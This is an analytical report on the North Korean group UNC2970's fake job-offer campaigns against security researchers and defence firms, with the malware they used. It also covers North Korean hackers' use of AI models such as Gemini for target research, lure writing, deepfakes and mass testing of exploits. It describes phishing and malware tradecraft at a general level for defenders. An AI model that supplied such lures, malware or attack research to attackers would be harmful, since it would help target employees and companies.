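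## The 2022–2023 campaign against security researchers and technology firms

In June 2022, Mandiant detected UNC2970 sending fake job offers to staff at a US technology company. Mandiant came to suspect that the group was targeting security researchers. Mandiant then responded to several more intrusions, at American and European media organisations, that also began with a fake recruiter. It described the campaign in a two-part report on 9 March 2023, almost three years before Google wrote about the group's use of Gemini.

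### From a LinkedIn message to a lasting backdoor

Mandiant's account combines several intrusions, but its example of a fake skills test shows the usual order of events. A supposed recruiter contacted the victim on LinkedIn, moved the conversation to WhatsApp and eventually sent a compressed file. The victim, who expected a test for a job application, found instructions to run TightVNC, a genuine program for controlling another computer remotely.

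The hackers had altered this copy, which Mandiant calls LIDSHIFT. It worked as TightVNC should, but as soon as it started, it also sent them the victim's username and computer name. When the victim opened a menu, LIDSHIFT loaded a second program, LIDSHOT, which sent back a fuller description of the computer and could download more malware.

In other cases the lure was a Word document with a job description. Its macros, small programs that run inside a document, fetched malicious code from websites the hackers had broken into. In several of the cases investigated, the hackers then installed a backdoor called PLANKWALK to keep their access.

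*It's Time to PuTTY! DPRK Job Opportunity Phishing via WhatsApp* (Maclachlan, Potaczek and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar approach at a media company. The hackers, whom Mandiant at first tracked as UNC4034, emailed the victim about a job at Amazon, then sent an "assessment" over WhatsApp. It contained an altered copy of PuTTY, a program that IT staff use to log in to servers. The altered copy installed a backdoor called AIRDRY.V2. Mandiant found the infection on 5 July 2022 and isolated the computer before the hackers could go further. VirusTotal (2022), a service that scans suspicious files, later found several more cases that it linked to the same activity with high confidence.

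| Malware | What it did |
|---|---|
| LIDSHIFT | Posed as TightVNC and loaded LIDSHOT |
| LIDSHOT | Described the computer to the hackers and downloaded more code |
| PLANKWALK | Gave the hackers a lasting foothold |
| AIRDRY.V2 | Gave similar access and could download extra functions |
| TOUCHSHIFT | Unpacked and ran other tools, including one that recorded keystrokes and one that took a screenshot every three seconds |
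| TOUCHMOVE | Decrypted and started other malware on one particular computer |
| SIDESHOW | Served as a backdoor with at least 49 commands |
| CLOUDBURST | Downloaded more code to computers elsewhere in the company |
| LIGHTSHIFT | Loaded LIGHTSHOW |
| LIGHTSHOW | Interfered with the parts of Windows that security software relies on |

An intrusion could spread beyond the person who answered the recruiter. In at least one investigation, Mandiant found that the hackers had used a compromised account to get into Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to manage employees' computers. They instructed Intune to deliver CLOUDBURST to other machines, then deleted the instruction. Mandiant could not recover the code that CLOUDBURST downloaded, so the purpose of this step is unknown.

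### Why security researchers are worth attacking

Security researchers are more likely than most people to recognise malware, but they may also know about software flaws that the maker has not fixed. This is the most obvious reason for UNC2970 to approach them. CISA's *Threat Actors Targeting Cybersecurity Researchers* (2021), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency about earlier attacks, lists exploits and zero-day vulnerabilities among the information the attackers wanted. Anyone who steals a researcher's notes on such a flaw gets the result of weeks or months of work, and can use it until somebody else finds the flaw.

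In the Washington Examiner's *Google says North Korean hackers are targeting security researchers*, Andrea Carcano, co-founder of the security company Nozomi Networks, said that researchers may sometimes browse technical websites on the same machine they use for development. An infection on that machine could give an attacker the researchers' latest findings.

UNC2970 could use this kind of knowledge in tools like LIGHTSHOW, which installed a genuine driver (software that lets Windows communicate with hardware) and exploited a known flaw in it to hide from security software. Defenders can learn to block a flawed driver, so the group benefits from having new ones to exploit. Mandiant's *Stealing the LIGHTSHOW (Part Two)* (2023) suggests that attacks on researchers could help the group expand its toolset in this way.

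Mandiant also found that UNC2970 already had access to another driver with a serious, unreported flaw, which the group apparently didn't know about. Mandiant's specialists confirmed the flaw and told the company responsible. If UNC2970 had stolen notes from a researcher who knew about the flaw, the group could have used it before anyone fixed it.

Some security staff also have access to their clients' systems. In 2021, according to Microsoft's *ZINC attacks against security researchers*, North Korean hackers targeted penetration testers, whom companies pay to try breaking into their networks. A tester may hold a client's passwords, a plan of its network and a list of its unfixed weaknesses. Mandiant does not report that UNC2970 reached any client this way, but the possibility makes a small security firm a more valuable target than its size suggests. This may help explain why the group later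 used Gemini to look up cybersecurity companies as well as defence firms.

In at least one case, UNC2970's recruiter kept talking to a victim after security software had detected the malicious file, and asked for screenshots of the detection. The screenshots could have helped the hackers work out why the file was detected.

### The January 2021 precedent

North Korean hackers had approached security researchers before. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021), a Google report, described a group that had posed as fellow researchers, with a blog about software flaws and several Twitter accounts that promoted it. Some real researchers had written guest posts for the blog without knowing who ran it. After making contact, the hackers proposed working together on a vulnerability and sent a programming project containing hidden malware. Other researchers' computers were infected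 after they visited the blog, although their copies of Windows and Chrome were up to date.

The same hackers soon began to pose as recruiters too. In March 2021, Google's *Update on campaign targeting security researchers* identified two LinkedIn accounts that impersonated recruiters for antivirus and security companies. That November, Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) reported that the group had offered fake jobs at Samsung to employees of South Korean companies that sell anti-malware software. The attached job description would not open properly, and when targets complained, the hackers sent them a link to a malicious "Secure PDF Reader".

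Google attributed the January 2021 campaign to a North Korean government-backed entity without naming a group. Microsoft, as quoted by Security Affairs, attributed it with high confidence to ZINC (now Diamond Sleet), whose activity in 2022 overlapped with UNC2970's.

Other evidence connects the 2021 campaign with fake recruiters. Weidemann (2022), in *Countering threats from North Korea*, described an Operation Dream Job campaign against more than 250 people at ten companies, in which the attackers posed as recruiters from Disney, Google and Oracle in emails. One hacked website appears in Google's lists for both this campaign and the one against researchers. The malicious PDF reader also suggests a link, because Microsoft (2022) described the use of an altered reader named "SecurePDF" as a technique unique to ZINC.

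None of this shows that UNC2970 ran the 2021 campaign. Mandiant wrote in 2023 that the targeting of researchers suggested "a shift in strategy or an expansion" by UNC2970, which it probably would not have written if it had already attributed the earlier attacks to the group. The two campaigns probably came from closely related North Korean teams, or perhaps from the same one, but nobody has published evidence that establishes which.

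### What Mandiant could attribute

Mandiant attributed the 2022 intrusions to UNC2970 and, in the same report, linked the group to TEMP.Hermit with high confidence. In *Beyond Lazarus*, Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya (2026) still treat TEMP.Hermit as a distinct cluster, one of six into which they divide the old Lazarus Group. They also report that North Korea has renamed its RGB intelligence service the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau.

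Mandiant was less sure about the intended victims. In the first part of its report, it only "suspects" that UNC2970 specifically targeted security researchers in the June 2022 operation. The second part, published the same day, refers to the group's "continued targeting of security researchers" without this qualification but adds no evidence, so the first part's more cautious wording is safer to rely on. Mandiant does not say how many researchers the group approached or whether it stole any of their work.

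Microsoft attributed the overlapping campaign to ZINC with high confidence and found that it mainly targeted engineers and technical support staff at media and IT companies in the United Kingdom, India and the United States. Such people often have wide access to their employer's systems. UNC2970 may have approached researchers for the same kind of access, with no particular interest in their research.

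In November 2022, Microsoft (2022) counted 125 people or organisations in 34 countries that the hackers had targeted in the overlapping campaign. Microsoft said the hackers had compromised "numerous organizations" but did not say how many of the attacks succeeded.

### Research and personas before AI

The attacks that Mandiant dates precisely took place in June and July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so they are a useful baseline for judging what a language model could add to UNC2970's work.

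UNC2970's fake recruiters were already convincing, and Mandiant called their imitations of real LinkedIn users "well designed and professionally curated". Copying a real person's profile provides a believable career and natural English without much writing. Other North Koreans did the same when they applied for jobs. *North Korean fraudsters suspected of copying people’s LinkedIn and Indeed profiles* (Taylor, 2022) reports Mandiant's finding that applicants to American cryptocurrency firms had built their CVs from pieces of real profiles.

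Earlier personas had been less carefully made. One of the recruiters that Google found in March 2021 claimed to be a director at "Trend Macro", apparently a mistake for the security company Trend Micro. A language model might have caught the error. The hackers in that campaign had also posted a video of a supposed attack on Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. When viewers pointed out that it was fake, the hackers used a second account to insist that it was real.

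UNC2970 also researched its victims without any reported help from AI. It adapted job descriptions to particular people and named the files in the skills test after the company where the victim hoped to work. Microsoft found that the recruiters in the overlapping campaign tailored their messages to each target's profession or background. The choice of programs also suited the targets, since an engineer would not be surprised to need PuTTY or TightVNC for a technical test. This tailoring required the kind of information about companies and jobs that UNC2970 later looked up with Gemini.

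Some of the later malware required research on the victim's own computer. TOUCHMOVE could decrypt its files only on a computer with the right hardware details, so Mandiant concluded that UNC2970 had built each copy after studying the victim's machine. LIGHTSHOW would not run fully unless the computer had a specific name. The hackers had to collect these details after breaking in, because they could not find them on a company website, on LinkedIn or by searching public information with Gemini.

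AI could therefore have helped UNC2970 most before the break-in, though the group could already do that work without it. Mandiant's report does not give the hours spent on each target, the number of people approached or the share who replied, so it cannot show how much time AI might have saved.

Talking to targets may have taken longer than researching them. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes new attacks, probably by the hackers behind the 2021 campaign, in which they talked to one researcher for months before sending a malicious file. Using a model to keep up such conversations would save far more labour than using one for the salary searches that Google reported.

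## Tailored job offers to aerospace, energy and defence staff, 2024–2025

In June 2024, Mandiant found UNC2970 using a fake job offer to break into a multinational energy company. Later that month, it found more lures in which the hackers posed as an energy company and as an aerospace organisation. Galli and colleagues described the campaign that September and compared the hackers' job description with the genuine advertisement it was based on. The comparison helps explain why a fake recruiter studies job roles.

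### A job description with its own PDF reader

The recruiter contacted the victim by email and WhatsApp, then sent a password-protected archive containing what looked like a job description for a vice president of business development at "BAE", presumably the defence manufacturer BAE Systems. The hackers had encrypted the file so that an ordinary PDF reader could not open it, and put a doctored copy of SumatraPDF, a free reader, in the same archive. Galli and colleagues think the recruiter probably told the victim to use this copy. They do not quote the recruiter's reason, but confidentiality would be believable for such a senior post.

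Most of the reader was genuine, but the hackers had altered one component, which Mandiant calls BURNBOOK. When the victim opened the file, BURNBOOK decrypted and displayed the promised job description. In the background, it decrypted a backdoor called MISTPEN from the same file and started it. Another program, TEARPAGE, loaded the backdoor again after the computer restarted. MISTPEN does little except download and run other programs, which let the hackers decide later what to do with the computer.

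SumatraPDF's source code is public, so the hackers could modify an older version and build their own copy without needing a flaw in the program.

Mandiant also found an earlier version of the kit, in which MISTPEN exchanged messages with the hackers through the hacked websites of small businesses, including a construction company in Karachi and a television installer in South Africa. The later version used Microsoft's online services, which office computers contact all day, so its traffic was probably harder to notice. The later BURNBOOK also showed the job description only if it could reach Google's website. Galli and colleagues think the hackers added this check to hinder analysis, since analysts often open suspicious files on machines with no internet connection.

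Mandiant has not published what the hackers took from the energy company, if they took anything.

### Two deleted lines

UNC2970's version left out two lines from the genuine advertisement, a request for "United States Air Force or highly comparable experience" and a line giving McLean, Virginia, as the preferred location. Both changes fit the view of Galli and colleagues that the hackers were tailoring the post to the victim.

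Each deletion removes a reason for the target to lose interest. A manager at an energy company who had never worked with the Air Force might wonder why a recruiter had sent them the original advertisement, and someone who lived far from Virginia might not want to move. If the hackers had these objections in mind, they had compared the job's requirements with the victim's career, which they could have learned about from a professional profile or by asking the victim on WhatsApp.

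The hackers may instead have wanted a file they could send to several people, since an advertisement without a military requirement or a preferred location suits almost anybody better. They would still have had to read the advertisement carefully, but not to research an individual. Two deleted lines are too little evidence to decide between the explanations, and Mandiant has not published the victim's background.

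Both changes that Mandiant quotes are deletions, which require no skill in written English, and the rest of the text was fluent because a real employer had written it. A language model would therefore have added little to the wording of this lure. It could have saved more time earlier, by finding a vacancy that nearly suited a particular manager and identifying the lines that did not fit. Mandiant does not report that UNC2970 used AI for this in 2024.

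UNC2970 seems to have chosen senior posts to reach people with confidential information. A head of business development, for example, is likely to know which contracts a company is bidding for and what it plans to sell. The job also has to be a plausible next step for the target, since a senior executive would probably ignore an offer of a junior post.

Mandiant found another archive with the same structure on VirusTotal. Its job description matched a genuine one from the nuclear energy sector. The upload does not show who received the file, only that the hackers had prepared an offer for someone with that background.

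The 2024 campaign is much weaker evidence about pay. Neither deleted line concerned salary, and Mandiant mentions no salary figure in the job description or the recruiter's messages.

### The attacks on European drone makers

The next well-documented wave was in Europe. ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), a press release from the Slovak security company, announced on 23 October that hackers had attacked three defence firms in Central and Southeastern Europe. The attacks came one after another, starting in late March.

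ESET does not name the companies but describes them as a metal engineering company in Southeastern Europe, and an aircraft component manufacturer and a defence company in Central Europe. They make different kinds of military equipment or parts, much of which European governments have sent to Ukraine. At least two work on drones, one making critical components and the other reportedly designing software.

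The lure closely resembled the one UNC2970 had used the year before. ESET says the hackers probably got in with a fake offer of a lucrative job, sent with a job description and a doctored PDF reader to open it. ESET does not reproduce the offers or identify the jobs, so outsiders cannot check how well they suited the recipients. Mandiant's report is better evidence on that point.

The main malware was ScoringMathTea, which has around 40 commands and gives the hackers full control of a computer. It dates back to at least October 2022, when its installer posed as a job offer from Airbus. ESET has since seen it in attacks on an Indian technology company, a Polish defence company, a British industrial automation company and, in September 2025, an Italian aerospace company.

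The hackers have barely changed ScoringMathTea in three years, but they keep changing the programs that deliver it, hiding them in altered copies of different free software so that security products do not recognise them. The job offer has also stayed much the same, presumably because people still accept it.

### What the hackers may have wanted from the drone makers

ESET believes the hackers were probably after proprietary information and manufacturing know-how, at least partly about drones. It bases this on the victims' products, North Korea's needs and one word in the malware. It did not see which files the hackers looked for, and says it can only hypothesise about the details.

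The word "Drone" appears in the internal name of a program that the hackers used in all three attacks. ESET thinks it refers both to the aircraft and to the hackers' own name for the campaign. This is useful evidence because it comes from the hackers, who had no reason to expect outsiders to read it. But it is only one word, and programmers also use "drone" for a computer under someone else's control.

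ESET notes that North Korea's main reconnaissance drone, the Saetbyol-4, looks like an exact copy of the American RQ-4 Global Hawk, and that its Saetbyol-9 strongly resembles the MQ-9 Reaper. The model numbers also match. Engineers can copy an aircraft's outline from photographs, but they can learn little that way about its software or how a factory makes its parts. North Korea is reportedly building a factory to mass-produce drones, so it would need this kind of knowledge.

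The war in Ukraine provides another motive. North Korean soldiers were deployed in Russia at the time of the attacks, reportedly to help repel Ukrainian forces in the Kursk region. One of the targeted companies helps make at least two drone models used in Ukraine, which those soldiers may have encountered. The same company supplies parts for unmanned helicopters, which North Korea is developing but has not yet managed to turn into weapons.

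ESET also considered whether the hackers wanted information on South Korea's weapons, but found no sign that the companies supply the South Korean armed forces. That makes the drone explanation somewhat more likely, though the hackers could have wanted information on other Western weapons from the same companies.

### Can the drone attacks be tied to UNC2970?

ESET attributes the attacks to Lazarus Group with high confidence and considers them part of Operation Dream Job. It bases this on the fake job offers, the choice of victims, the use of ScoringMathTea and a way of hiding malware in free software that ESET considers specific to the operation. It does not attribute the attacks to UNC2970.

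Several details point towards UNC2970. In some cases the hackers used BinMergeLoader, a downloader that ESET describes as similar to MISTPEN. Both communicate through the same Microsoft service. ESET also lists altered copies of the PDF component that UNC2970 had turned into BURNBOOK and of TightVNC, the remote-control program that UNC2970 had altered in 2022. It cites Mandiant's September 2024 report as an account of Lazarus's tools in Operation Dream Job, so ESET treats UNC2970's campaign as part of that operation.

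In August 2026, Check Point Research reported a new wave of Dream Job attacks on defence organisations in Europe, India and Brazil. A summary of the wave by the security company Hive Pro lists both MISTPEN and ForestTiger, another name for ScoringMathTea. If the summary is right, the hackers had access to both UNC2970's backdoor and the main malware from the drone attacks.

This evidence does not identify the attacker. North Korean groups share code, so two teams could have obtained the same tools from one supplier. Hive Pro does not help distinguish the groups, because it treats Diamond Sleet, Citrine Sleet and Jade Sleet as names for one group, while Microsoft tracks them separately. UNC2970 or a team that works closely with it may well have attacked the drone makers, but the published evidence firmly supports only a broader attribution to Lazarus Group.

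### Why hiring has become a way into defence firms

On 10 February 2026, two days before its report on the misuse of Gemini, Google published *Threats to the defense industrial base*, a study by its Threat Intelligence Group. A key theme of the study is that attackers target employees and abuse the hiring process at defence and aerospace firms worldwide. Its examples are North Korea's fake IT workers, Iranian spies who imitate recruitment websites, and hackers who write to defence contractors' staff at their personal email addresses.

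With all these methods, much of the activity "evades traditional enterprise security visibility". According to The Hacker News, Google also sees attackers targeting individual people and single devices, or working in ways that avoid the security software on company computers. An attack on one person produces fewer warning signs than an attempt to break into a whole network.

In June 2024 the archive arrived over WhatsApp, where the victim's employer could not see it. After the victim opened the file, Mandiant observed the doctored reader on the infected computer making a suspicious connection to a university's hacked website. Delivery over WhatsApp hides only part of the attack, and defenders may notice the malware if it runs on a company computer.

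Groups from other countries also use job offers this way. According to The Hacker News, the Iranian group UNC1549 runs campaigns in the style of Dream Job against aerospace and defence companies in the Middle East. Another Iranian group, UNC6446, hid malware in CV-writing and personality-test programs. APT5, a Chinese group, sent tailored lures to current and former employees of large aerospace and defence contractors. A fake job offer to a defence engineer is therefore not enough to identify the sender as North Korean, let alone as UNC2970.

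Other North Korean groups attack the same industry in different ways. APT45 used malware called SmallTiger against South Korean defence, semiconductor and car manufacturers. APT43 probably set up internet infrastructure that imitated German and American defence organisations, and used it to install a backdoor. China and its associated groups, however, remain "by volume the most active threat" to the industry, according to Google's study as quoted by California Insider.

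Some North Koreans try to join defence firms as employees. SecureWorld's *North Korean IT Workers Expand Global Reach and Tactics* describes one worker whom Google caught using at least 12 personas to apply for jobs in Europe and the United States, including some in government and defence contracting. The worker used some of the personas as references for each other. Such a worker would earn money for the state even without stealing anything, so an application to a defence firm is weaker evidence of espionage than a lure containing a backdoor.

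### What North Korea wants from the defence industry

Governments have described the purpose of these attacks more directly than security companies have. Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV) and South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) warned in their *Joint Cyber Security Advisory* of 19 February 2024 about attacks on defence companies and research centres that the agencies consider "highly likely" to be North Korean.

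BfV and NIS believe that North Korea uses stolen technology to modernise conventional weapons, improve their performance and develop new strategic weapons. Cyber Daily quotes ballistic missiles, reconnaissance satellites and submarines as examples. The agencies also call cyber espionage a "cost-effective" way to obtain military technology. Heavy sanctions make it hard for North Korea to buy a submarine design or hire the people who produced it, but its operatives can pose as recruiters with little more than an internet connection.

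The advisory's examples do not include drones. It came out before North Korean troops joined Russia's war, and ESET notes that many observers think the experience of that war has strengthened North Korea's commitment to its drone programme. The list of technology North Korea wants has probably grown since 2024, so companies that did not seem obvious targets then, such as a maker of drone parts, may be more attractive now.

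The two agencies have access to secret intelligence and do not publish the evidence for their assessment. South Korea is also North Korea's main military rival, so its intelligence service is well placed to observe the problem but has an interest in how others see it. However, the agencies' conclusion agrees with what ESET independently inferred from the malware and the victims' products.

One of the advisory's two detailed cases is a campaign of fake job offers by Lazarus Group. According to Cyber Daily, the hackers created an account on an online job portal and used it to look for defence workers who might want to change jobs. The Defense Post reports that the supposed recruiters then held detailed conversations on selected topics to keep the target's interest, moved to other messaging services and sent recruitment tests or documents containing malware.

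In this case the hackers used the job portal for much of the profiling that UNC2970 later did with Gemini. The portal listed people by employer and speciality, and gave the hackers a topic for conversation. A language model can combine such information with other public sources and summarise it, but the hackers' method already worked before they used one.

### How UNC2970's Gemini searches match these cases

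Google Threat Intelligence Group says UNC2970 looked up major cybersecurity and defence companies, specific technical job roles, and salaries. The table pairs each item with its likely use in the job-offer campaigns. These pairings are inferences, because Google has not linked the searches to any of these attacks, and the 2024 and 2025 campaigns described here began before the last quarter of 2025, the period its report covers. The campaigns show how such information can be used, but not how UNC2970 used Gemini's answers.

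| What UNC2970 looked up | Likely use, judging by the cases | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Major defence companies | Choosing a company to attack or an employer to imitate, such as BAE | Strong |
| Major cybersecurity companies | The same, with security staff as possible targets | Moderate, with support mainly from 2022 and 2026 |
| Technical job roles | Choosing a vacancy that suits the target and editing its requirements | Strong for roles in general, weaker for technical ones |
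| Salaries | Making the offer attractive and believable | Weak, because no case includes a published figure |

The company named in a UNC2970 job offer may not be the one under attack. In June 2024, the victim worked at an energy company and the job was apparently at BAE. If UNC2970 asked Gemini about a large defence manufacturer, it may have been planning to break into that company or to use its name in an offer to another company's staff. Google's description of the companies as "high-value targets" suggests the first, but the group's record is reason to consider both.

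TechRadar reports that in the 2026 wave, Lazarus advertised fake jobs at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and at Enveil, a data security company. The adverts got past Google's filters, and some of the hackers' fake websites appeared at the top of search results. The hackers also imitated Enveil's website to distribute a doctored PDF viewer, using the company's reputation to deceive people in defence and aerospace.

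The job roles match only partly. Google says UNC2970 looked up technical roles, while the job description that Mandiant compared was for a business executive. Technical roles are closer to the 2022 campaign, in which the group sent skills tests to people who worked with computers. They would also suit an attempt to steal manufacturing know-how like the one ESET suspects, because engineers hold much of that knowledge. UNC2970 may have been moving back towards technical staff in late 2025, or Google may have mentioned only some of the roles the group looked up.

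Salary is the hardest item to match. ESET calls the fake offers lucrative and TechRadar mentions "amazing salaries", but neither gives an amount. Hackers who only wanted to impress could invent a large number without any research, but they would have more reason to look up real pay if they worried that an experienced engineer would notice an implausible figure. Comparing an actual offer from one of these campaigns with normal pay for the same job would help show which approach the hackers take.

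## North Korean hackers' use of AI from 2024 to late 2026

Google had already seen North Koreans use Gemini to research jobs they apparently wanted to apply for, and this practice might explain why UNC2970 looked up salaries. No published job offer explains those searches. Google and Microsoft have since described other North Korean groups using AI to write messages, invent companies and produce malware, so UNC2970's searches now look like one of the more modest cases.

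### Google's January 2025 report

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, describes how government-backed hackers used the Gemini web application. Most of this activity presumably took place in 2024. Google's analysts matched technical traces of hackers they already tracked to activity on Google's own services, then examined the prompts, partly with a language model.

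Google has not said that it identified UNC2970 the same way a year later, but it had no obvious reason to abandon the method. If Google did use it again, the salary searches independently support the identification.

Groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, and Iran and China used it most. North Korean hackers looked for free web hosting, researched companies in several industries and countries, and asked for help with malicious code and avoiding detection. They also asked about cryptocurrency, the South Korean military and US forces in South Korea. Some researched jobs and drafted cover letters.

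Google concluded that AI helped hackers work faster and on a larger scale but had not given them new abilities. Gemini helped with common tasks such as summarising and writing, while more elaborate or openly malicious requests set off its safeguards. UNC2970's questions about companies and jobs were routine, so Gemini probably answered them. Iranian groups had already asked it similar questions about defence organisations and cybersecurity companies.

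### Could UNC2970 have been preparing fake job applications?

In January 2025, Google thought North Korean hackers' cover letters and job research would probably help the country place IT workers in Western companies. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group interpreted UNC2970's research into roles and pay as preparation for posing as recruiters, and did not mention the IT worker scheme.

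The searches could have served the IT worker scheme. An applicant needs to know which skills an employer wants and often has to name an expected salary. Workers who take these jobs mainly to earn money also have reason to find out which ones pay best. In March 2026, Microsoft reported that Jasper Sleet, its name for a group of North Korean IT workers, uses AI to review job postings and list the required skills, then adapts false identities to match. CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* adds that some of these postings were on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work.

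However, Microsoft found that two other North Korean groups, Coral Sleet and Sapphire Sleet, do the same kind of research into the job market. These groups often break into companies by offering people a job interview or a chance to make money. Someone researching the job market could therefore be either a fake worker or a fake recruiter, and analysts need other clues to tell them apart.

| Clue | What would suggest a fake worker | What would suggest a fake recruiter | What Google reported about UNC2970 |
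|---|---|---|---|
| Documents written with Gemini | CVs and cover letters | Job descriptions and messages to employees | None |
| Companies researched | Those that hire remote staff | Those with valuable secrets or a name worth borrowing | Major cybersecurity and defence companies |
| Questions about pay | What salary to ask for | What salary to offer | An interest in salaries, but not the wording of the questions |
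| The group's record | Earning wages under false names | Approaching employees with fake offers | Consistently posing as recruiters |

The group's record is the strongest of these clues, and probably the main reason Google interpreted the two cases differently. In January 2025, Google summarised the job research without naming the group behind it, and the cover letters were a good indication that the research was for job applications, because recruiters do not write them. In February 2026, Google named UNC2970, which had posed as recruiters for years, and reported no cover letters. The choice of companies is a weaker clue. Large defence manufacturers tend to vet new staff closely, which makes it hard for fake workers to get hired, but at least one fake worker has applied for defence jobs.

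Google's reading, that UNC2970 was profiling targets, is the more likely one, since Mandiant's accounts of the group describe fake recruiters and no fake employees. But a group's record can mislead, because some North Korean groups combine IT worker schemes with other operations. Microsoft counts Coral Sleet as part of the IT worker activity, yet it also builds websites for fake companies and writes malware. UNC2970 could likewise have researched jobs for North Korean applicants, and Google's short passage might leave out any cover letters the group drafted with Gemini.

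Morris writes in *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups* that UNC2970 built detailed profiles of defence and cybersecurity professionals in support of Operation Dream Job. Google's passage does not mention the operation or any research on individual professionals.

### Messages, excuses and deepfakes

On 5 November 2025, during the quarter in which UNC2970 made its searches, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how two other North Korean groups had used Gemini, but did not mention UNC2970.

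UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, used Gemini to write lures and other messages, including Spanish-language work excuses and requests to reschedule meetings. A hacker who poses as a business contact for weeks has to write many such messages, and a clumsy one could reveal the deception. With Gemini, the group could approach Spanish speakers without a member who wrote Spanish well.

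UNC1069 also asked Gemini where cryptocurrency wallet programs store their data. It tried to get code for stealing cryptocurrency and fake software update instructions that would trick people into giving up their passwords. Google describes these as attempts and does not say how much of this material Gemini supplied.

Separately, the group used deepfake images and videos of real people in the cryptocurrency industry to persuade targets to install a backdoor disguised as a Zoom component. Google does not say which company's tool produced the deepfakes.

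The second group, UNC4899, is known for reaching its victims through their software suppliers. It used Gemini to write code, research software flaws and improve its tools. Google thought the group was probably preparing to attack web browsers and edge devices, the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet.

UNC1069's messages are a better example of AI-assisted phishing than anything Google reported about UNC2970, because Gemini wrote text meant for a victim. Google still judged that Gemini made UNC1069 more productive but did not give it a new capability, an assessment similar to the one in its January report.

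### Thousands of prompts about software flaws

North Korean hackers also use language models to study weaknesses in software. In an earlier investigation with OpenAI, Microsoft found that the group it calls Emerald Sleet had used such models to research publicly reported flaws, including one in a Microsoft diagnostic tool. The models could explain technical details faster than the group could work them out by reading.

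By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen the North Korean group APT45 send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known security flaws one by one and check whether sample attack code for them worked. Google saw clear signs of automation in this kind of research, which suggests that a program sent many of the prompts.

The flaws were already public, so the software's makers had probably fixed many of them. But organisations often install fixes late, and a hacker with a large stock of tested attacks is more likely to have one that works on a particular victim. Google says managing such a stock without AI would be impractical. It does not describe any break-in that resulted from these attacks.

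APT45 appears to have used AI for work on a scale that its staff could not have managed alone. This is a larger benefit than the time Gemini probably saved UNC2970 on work the group could already do.

Google's May report does not mention UNC2970.

### Fake workers and fake companies in early 2026

In March 2026, a few weeks after Google published its passage on UNC2970, Microsoft reported that another North Korean group, Jasper Sleet, had used an application called Faceswap to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for their CVs. The group sometimes used the same portrait, slightly altered, for several invented people. Its workers also used voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews.

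The workers kept using AI after companies hired them. They used it to translate messages, write replies to colleagues, answer technical questions and produce code, which helped them keep jobs they might otherwise have lost. IntelFusions, a security news site, has separately reported on North Korean fake hires who used OpenAI's ChatGPT to pass interviews.

Microsoft says Coral Sleet used AI to create websites for fake companies, set up servers, and test and deploy malware. Some of the malware contained signs that a model had helped write it, such as emoji ticks and crosses to mark success or failure, and chatty comments explaining each step. Programmers sometimes write this way too, so these signs are not conclusive.

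Coral Sleet did some of this with agentic AI, which can plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Microsoft had not yet seen hackers use such systems on a large scale, mainly because the systems were unreliable and risky to use in an operation. In most cases it had seen, a model produced text, code or images, while people chose the targets and decided when to attack.

### Microsoft's four-stage scale

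Seven months later, on 29 October, Microsoft published *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026). According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft ranked the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale: emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. An emerging group is only experimenting with AI, while an operationalized group has made it part of its whole workflow. The names of the middle stages suggest steadily wider and faster use.

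| Stage | Groups | Examples of their activity |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | None | None |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Voice and video that AI may have generated |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Diamond Sleet's fake telecommunications companies; Onyx Sleet's lure files; Sapphire Sleet's improved malware |
| Operationalized | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Jade Sleet's fake recruiters; Coral Sleet's system for hiding malware in private code collections; Jasper Sleet's CVs and interview answers |

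The scale measures how widely a group uses AI, not how much damage it does, so a low-ranked group could still steal something important. The ranking also depends on what Microsoft can see. A group that hides its use of AI well, or uses it mainly for research that leaves no trace in its malware or messages, would probably rank too low. UNC2970's searches were research of this sort, and Google could report them only because the group had used a Google product.

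### Three fake companies in a week

Jade Sleet's June 2026 campaign is the closest later parallel to what Google thought UNC2970 was preparing. Between 8 and 12 June, Jade Sleet posed as a company that used AI to analyse blockchains, the shared records of cryptocurrency transactions. It approached people working in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment. According to IntelFusions, it then repeated the approach with two more fake companies within the same week. Each company had its own web addresses and social media profiles, and the supposed recruiters knew enough about its industry to sound convincing.

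Creating a fake company takes more work than posing as a recruiter from a real one. UNC2970 could use BAE's name and an existing job advertisement, whereas Jade Sleet had to invent a business, describe what it did and make it look believable online. A language model can draft most of that material in an afternoon.

Microsoft took the campaign's speed and breadth as a sign that Jade Sleet had used generative AI to learn about its targets and reach more of them. This inference is reasonable but indirect. A group with enough staff could also have prepared three companies over several months and introduced them in the same week.

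### More than 100 lure files

The evidence about Onyx Sleet is more concrete. Microsoft found over 100 PDF lures with details specific to their targets, which the group had created in August and September 2026. The files' creation times showed that the group had made dozens of them within minutes. Onyx Sleet used the files in a large phishing campaign against people in South Korea.

Nobody could have edited dozens of documents by hand in that time. However, a simple program that inserts names into a template could produce them quickly, so the timing is stronger evidence of automation than of AI. Microsoft considers it "highly likely" that an AI platform produced the files.

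Speed also lets the hackers quickly replace a file when a security product starts blocking it. In 2024, UNC2970 carefully removed two lines from a genuine job advertisement, apparently to suit one manager or a small group. If AI can tailor lures this closely for a hundred people at once, hackers no longer have to choose between a few tailored lures and many generic ones. IntelFusions' account of Microsoft's findings does not include how many recipients opened the files.

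### Diamond Sleet and UNC2970

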